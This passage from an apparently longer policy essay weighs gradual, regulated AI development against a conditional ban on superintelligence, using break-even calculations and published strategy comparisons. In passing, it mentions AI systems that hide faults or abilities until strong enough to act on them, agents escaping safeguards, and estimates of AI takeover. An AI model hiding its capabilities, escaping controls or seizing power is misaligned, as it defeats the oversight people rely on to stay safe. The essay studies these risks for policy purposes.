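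Supporters of pacing can reply that safety research may make dangers easier to see, in which case each month gained is useful even though development continues. Milder forms of a final failure might also appear earlier, and the Hugging Face attack may have been one. Suppose 70% of the faults that could cause a loss of control would first show up in a weaker model, and developers fixed every one they saw. Gradual development would then remove up to 70% of the danger. That would be a great achievement, but it would not remove the faults that appear only in very capable systems, or that a system hides until it is strong enough to act on them. Supporters of a ban worry most about these faults, and slower releases may never reveal them.

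Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He agrees that careless developers can make things much worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good engineering and moderate caution will also be enough for superintelligence.

The other main objection is that competitors won't slow down. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful, careful company attracts talented staff and customers, pushing its rivals to copy its methods. He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best company's safety is inadequate. A legal speed limit would solve part of this problem, since no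 American company would fall behind another by obeying it.

China is harder to deal with. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, the slowdown he hopes for could use up the entire American lead. Tighter export controls, which he supports, might widen the lead, and Chinese developers might progress more slowly if they had fewer new American ideas to copy. Lifland doubts this would be enough, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show Beijing that the US was serious. He would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the US could without losing.

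### Whether pacing mainly helps the companies

Opponents of regulation also object to pacing. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, or bending the rules to an industry's advantage. Critics could make the same charge against Amodei's plan, because Anthropic would gain from it in three ways. Large companies can afford auditors, evaluators and months of waiting, while a small rival might run out of money. Slower development also helps whichever company is ahead, and export controls protect American companies from Chinese competitors.

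Some details don't fit this suspicion well. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not have to comply. The speed limit would hurt the leading company most, because it would delay the use of its best new model while others catch up. And a company trying to write convenient rules would probably want federal law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits, but Amodei opposes broad overrides of state law and rejects the shield from lawsuits.

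The suspicion still has some basis, because a company would face these burdens just as it began to threaten the leaders, and the evaluators might come to depend on the companies for access and work. Legislators could reduce the danger by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators. But a company can profit from a rule that is also good for everyone else, as honest food producers do from laws against contaminated food. Parekh describes Nvidia's chief executive as the main dissenter from Amodei's first essay, and Nvidia has interests too, since a slower race would need fewer of the chips it sells.

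### Where pacing and a conditional prohibition part

Measures to slow AI development end under different conditions. A waiting period ends after a set time, regardless of what researchers have learned, while a pause triggered by a capability threshold ends when the developer meets a safety standard. A prohibition like the one in the Statement on Superintelligence would also require public support before it was lifted.

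| | Waiting period | Capability thresholds | Conditional prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What allows a developer to go ahead | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | Safety and security that match the model's capabilities | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Result if nobody learns to control superintelligence | Someone can build it, but later | Depends on how strict the standard is | Nobody may build it |
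| Who decides | An agency | Whoever sets and applies the standard | Scientists and the public, by a method still to be chosen |

If a company in 2029 planned a model that would probably be superintelligent, and experts disagreed about whether anyone could control it, a waiting period alone would let the company train the model and use it to develop its successor three months later. A conditional prohibition would prevent the company from starting training. Under capability thresholds, the experts' disagreement would stop the company if it had to show that it could keep control, but would probably let it proceed if the government had to show that the risk was unacceptable.

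Amodei's last principle could therefore become a conditional ban without changing its basic form. Legislators would have to set a threshold below superintelligence and, as with safety cases, require developers to provide convincing evidence before training that they could control the system.

A disagreement about rivals would remain. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Supporters of a prohibition think that a superintelligence nobody can control would be just as dangerous if Americans built it. If China kept building while the evidence of control was still missing, someone who shared Amodei's worry about authoritarian states might lower the standard to stay ahead, while a supporter of a prohibition would try to stop China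 instead.

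## Which policy does best under which assumptions

Whether a ban would do better than gradual development depends on how dangerous gradual development would be, how likely the ban is to hold, and what happens if it fails. People often argue as if one of these settled the matter. A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how they combine.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a government must choose between developing AI gradually, with safeguards, and banning superintelligence until people know how to control it. Five quantities matter:

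- *g* is the risk of catastrophe under the gradual policy.
- *h* is the chance that the ban holds until governments lift it.
- *f* is the risk of catastrophe if the ban fails.
- *l* is the risk that is left when someone builds superintelligence after the ban lifts.
- *c* is the loss from delay, such as deaths that earlier medicines would have prevented.

Apart from *h*, each is a share of the value of a good outcome, so losing 2% of that value through delay counts the same as a 2% chance of losing all of it. The gradual policy has an expected loss of *g*, and the ban has an expected loss of

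*h*(*l* + *c*) + (1 − *h*)*f*.

A failed ban could easily be more dangerous than gradual development, because developers might be working in secret or rushing to use stockpiled chips. When *f* is greater than both *g* and *l* + *c*, the ban does better if

*h* > (*f* − *g*)/(*f* − *l* − *c*).

The table assumes that *l* is 3% and *c* is 2%. If superintelligence would halve the world's deaths, a 2% loss corresponds to a delay of a little over five years.

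| Risk under the gradual policy (*g*) | Risk if the ban fails (*f*) | Chance of holding that the ban needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Anything higher | The ban loses even if it is sure to hold |
| 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 92% | About 2% |

In the 10% case, the ban loses 5% if it holds and 15% if it fails. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average loss is 10%, the same as under the gradual policy. In the 2% case, even a perfect ban loses 5%, so better enforcement could not make it worthwhile.

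The results depend heavily on how much a failed ban would raise the risk. With *g* at 10%, the ban needs only a 17% chance of holding if failure raises the risk to 11%, but an 80% chance if failure raises it to 30%. *Plan A by AI 2040* warns that if a negotiated slowdown broke down, the race that followed could be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down. Supporters of a ban therefore need to plan for its collapse as well as its enforcement.

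### Why the two camps talk past each other

Critics of a ban often argue that China would cheat or that inspectors would miss small clusters. These objections are strong for someone who puts the risk from gradual development at 10%, but they hardly matter to MIRI's researchers, who put it above 90%. If the risk is that high, even a ban with a one in 40 chance of holding is better than no ban.

Supporters of a ban make a similar mistake when they answer doubts about its value with better plans for inspections. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In the model, "infeasible" means that *h* is low, while "undesirable" means that *g* is small or *c* is large. Better verification would address only the first objection. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's reply that "we must ban AI too powerful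 for humans to control". Amodei would presumably agree that nobody should build such AI, but he thinks companies can build powerful AI that humans can control.

Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a worldwide halt. With the numbers in the table, a 10% risk favors a halt only if the halt has at least a 50% chance of holding. A risk that high does justify a very large effort, but the effort could go into a different policy.

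Evidence about enforcement should matter most to people between these extremes. If a failed ban is always five percentage points worse than gradual development, and *l* and *c* stay the same, the ban needs a 71% chance of holding to match it when *g* is 7%, and a 10% chance when *g* is 50%. Many informed estimates fall in that range.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats a ban as either holding or failing, but a ban that collapsed after ten years might still do a lot of good. Suppose researchers used those years to halve a 10% risk, and the rush after the collapse added five percentage points. The risk would be back at 10%, no worse than under gradual development, so the ban would be worth trying however likely it was to collapse.

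People also learn over time, so *l* and *c* depend on when governments lift the ban. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, bases this range on two yearly risks that safe superintelligence might remove. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year.

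If the risk from AI starts at 20% and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the ban should last about ten years by the first standard, leaving a risk of about 7%, and 29 years by the second, leaving about 1%. Carlsmith warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus before lifting a ban, because waiting is also dangerous. But in these simple models, a delay of at least a few years is still better if the initial risk is moderately high and safety research makes progress.

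A single figure for the loss from delay also doesn't show who bears it. A patient dying of a disease that superintelligence could cure might not survive a five-year delay, while a healthy child might lose almost nothing from it. Everyone would share the risk of catastrophe, but much of the profit from building superintelligence early could go to a few companies and countries.

Misuse and tyranny could change the result in either direction. Suppose a successful ban carried a 3% risk of permanent tyranny, and that such tyranny would be as bad as extinction. In the case with a 10% risk, the ban would then need a 71% chance of holding instead of 50%. But gradual development could also help a terrorist build a weapon or a company seize power, and a fair comparison would add those risks to *g*.

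Nobody knows the right numbers, but that isn't a reason to favour either policy by default. Someone who thinks *g* is equally likely to be 2% or 38% should choose as if it were 20%, provided a failed ban would be worse by the same amount in both cases. Near the break-even point, a small error can change which policy looks better, so a government should be wary of any argument for or against a ban that works only for a narrow range of estimates.

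### How researchers have compared the strategies

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four strategies. In a halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work and eventually use them. In a national project, the US government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI development worldwide. Light regulation mostly leaves companies alone, as the US did in 2025. Under mutual sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to attack dangerous projects.

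| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by Barnett and Scher, two MIRI researchers who already favoured a halt. They seem to be rating a halt that countries have already set up, since they list "difficult to implement" as a drawback but don't raise the risk of war or loss of control because of it. They also concede that a halt isn't a complete strategy, because people would still have to decide how to develop AI afterwards. The comparison is more useful for showing that strategies trade one danger for another. For example, a national project could keep AI away from terrorists but start a war with China.

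*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares strategies under different assumptions about how soon powerful AI arrives, as well as how hard alignment is. If powerful AI arrives very soon, a global moratorium might be necessary even if alignment is easy or moderately difficult, because researchers would still need time to do the alignment work. Someone who becomes more optimistic about alignment might therefore still favour a ban if they also come to expect superintelligence sooner.

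Neither comparison includes the kind of pacing that Amodei proposed in 2026. The closest published comparison is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. It is a detailed story about a plan that the project's researchers recommend but don't predict will happen. In the story, the US and China agree in 2029 to track chips and pause training while they set up inspections. Development then resumes slowly and in public, pauses again in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and continues towards superintelligence only in 2040.

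*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates of how this plan and its rivals would turn out if governments or companies attempted them from early 2029. It also includes the range of odds that five of the researchers gave for each plan happening.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
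| Sabotage of China's projects to gain time | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Slowdown through US regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Leading company slows down by itself | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Amodei's proposed law most resembles the slowdown through US regulation, which Lifland defines as lasting at least two months. Lifland's estimates imply a 55% risk of takeover under this policy. If a failed ban raised the risk to 60%, and *l* and *c* stayed at 3% and 2%, the ban would be the better choice with only a 9% chance of holding. Even if building superintelligence after the ban carried a 20% risk, a chance of about 13% would be enough.

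Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that the international slowdown is substantially better than the other plans in the table. The five researchers' individual estimates give this some support. They put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 10% to 55% in a race and 70% to 81% under the international slowdown. Although they disagree widely about how dangerous the present course is, each thinks the slowdown would raise that chance by at least about 15 percentage points. Greenblatt (2025), one of the five, had earlier put the risk of takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort.

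These researchers all worry a great deal about losing control of AI, and they rate their own plan highest. The table would be of little use to someone who puts the risk of a race at 2%. It also leaves out an indefinite halt, although the researchers are sympathetic to one and think it might be better than their plan.

### Measures that help under several strategies

Lifland and Amodei disagree about a pause, but they support many of the same measures. Lifland backs Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous training, even though regulators would have to make disputed judgements about what is dangerous.

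Verification is useful for almost any strategy. Inspectors who track chips could find a training run that violates a ban or check that a company is observing a waiting period. Countries that relied on sabotage would have to know what their rivals were building. Outside evaluators could check a company's safety case under a licensing system, or that it had stayed below the limit set by a ban.

Incident reports would help both sides test their estimates. If agents kept escaping despite better safeguards, *g* would look higher, and if escapes became rare as agents grew more capable, it would look lower. Amodei also welcomed the new US-China hotline for AI incidents, which could be useful whether or not they agree to a ban.

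Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions and mark which of four strategies the most important ones would help. Research on how much compute frontier models need, how to protect secret training methods and how to respond to an AI emergency would help all four. A government could therefore fund this work before deciding what it thinks of superintelligence.

### Where the strategies conflict

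The biggest disagreement is over whether to train stronger models while safety research continues. In *AI 2040*, countries keep improving AI until it matches the best human experts, partly so that it can help with alignment. Under an indefinite halt, researchers would have only existing models to study and use. The AI Futures Project's researchers prefer to keep training stronger models because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, and they want as much safety research as possible done by then.

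*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that its own proposed deal would dissolve or seriously weaken by 2040 at around 50%. If a halt had the same chance of collapsing in each decade, it would have only a one in eight chance of lasting 30 years. According to Hamamoto, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2040*, points out that nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia held for decades but the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

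Supporters of a halt can reply that AI capable of solving the hardest alignment problems may already be too dangerous to trust. A halt is also simpler, so regulators have fewer chances to get it wrong. Which approach is better depends mostly on how long an agreement would last and how much researchers could learn from existing models. If existing models can support ten years of useful work, there is little reason to build stronger ones during that time.

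The two approaches also disagree about publishing research. *AI 2040* makes nearly all AI research public, so that outsiders can spot dangers and companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders. MIRI's draft treaty forbids people from publishing methods that make general AI more capable. A government can't do both, and switching from openness to secrecy would be hard, because nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have already read.

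Another conflict is over what companies that take safety seriously should do. Alexander (2026) argues in *Against SURA* that they should help bring about a global pause but also prepare for not getting one. In that case, a careful company with a six-month lead could spend those months on alignment research with the strongest models available. A company that stopped alone would lose that chance. Alexander's opponents think such companies should stop anyway and warn the public.

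Suppose a company's lead would lower the risk by two percentage points if the race continued, while a global pause would lower it by 20. For stopping alone to be worth it, it would have to make a pause at least ten percentage points more likely. One company's decision seems unlikely to have that much influence, unless it led competitors or a government to act. But staying in the race also puts pressure on others, so the company's lead might be worth much less than two points.

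### The value of being able to stop

Carlsmith makes a strong case for "building the brakes", which means preparing to stop or slow AI development without necessarily doing so now. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably be unnecessary can still accept that humanity might need one to survive. If humanity does need one and nobody has prepared, it will have no way to slow down.

A version of the earlier model gives a rough estimate of this preparation's value. Suppose control is equally likely to be easy, with a 2% risk under gradual development, or hard, with a 40% risk. A ban has a 50% chance of holding, in which case the loss is still 5%. A failed ban is five percentage points worse than gradual development, whether control is easy or hard.

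| Policy | Loss if control is easy | Loss if control is hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual development with no ability to stop | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| Ban now | 6% | 25% | 15.5% |
| Gradual development, then a ban if control turns out to be hard | 2% | 25% | 13.5% |

Keeping the option to stop looks best, but only because the table assumes that governments always find out in time and then act. If they did so in only half of the hard cases, this policy's average loss would be about 17%, and banning now would be better. Keeping the option to stop is better than banning now only if governments would succeed in more than about 73% of the hard cases.

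It seems optimistic to expect a warning in time to stop. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous abilities, so governments should set conservative limits early instead of planning to stop at the last moment. A system that hid its abilities would make a timely warning even less likely. Governments might also ignore a clear warning, especially if a rival was close behind.

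Even an unreliable option can be valuable for a government that isn't willing to ban superintelligence now. If it worked in only one in five of the hard cases, it would reduce the average loss from 21% to 19.5%, or 120 million fewer expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Preparation could also make a ban more likely to hold. Raising that chance from 50% to 70% would reduce the loss under a ban in the hard case from 25% to 17%.

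Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a government could use the power to stop AI projects for authoritarian ends, but they think careful design and shared international control could reduce this danger. The option to stop will also lose value if governments prepare too slowly, because as training methods improve, a government that decides to stop will find it harder to make others stop too.
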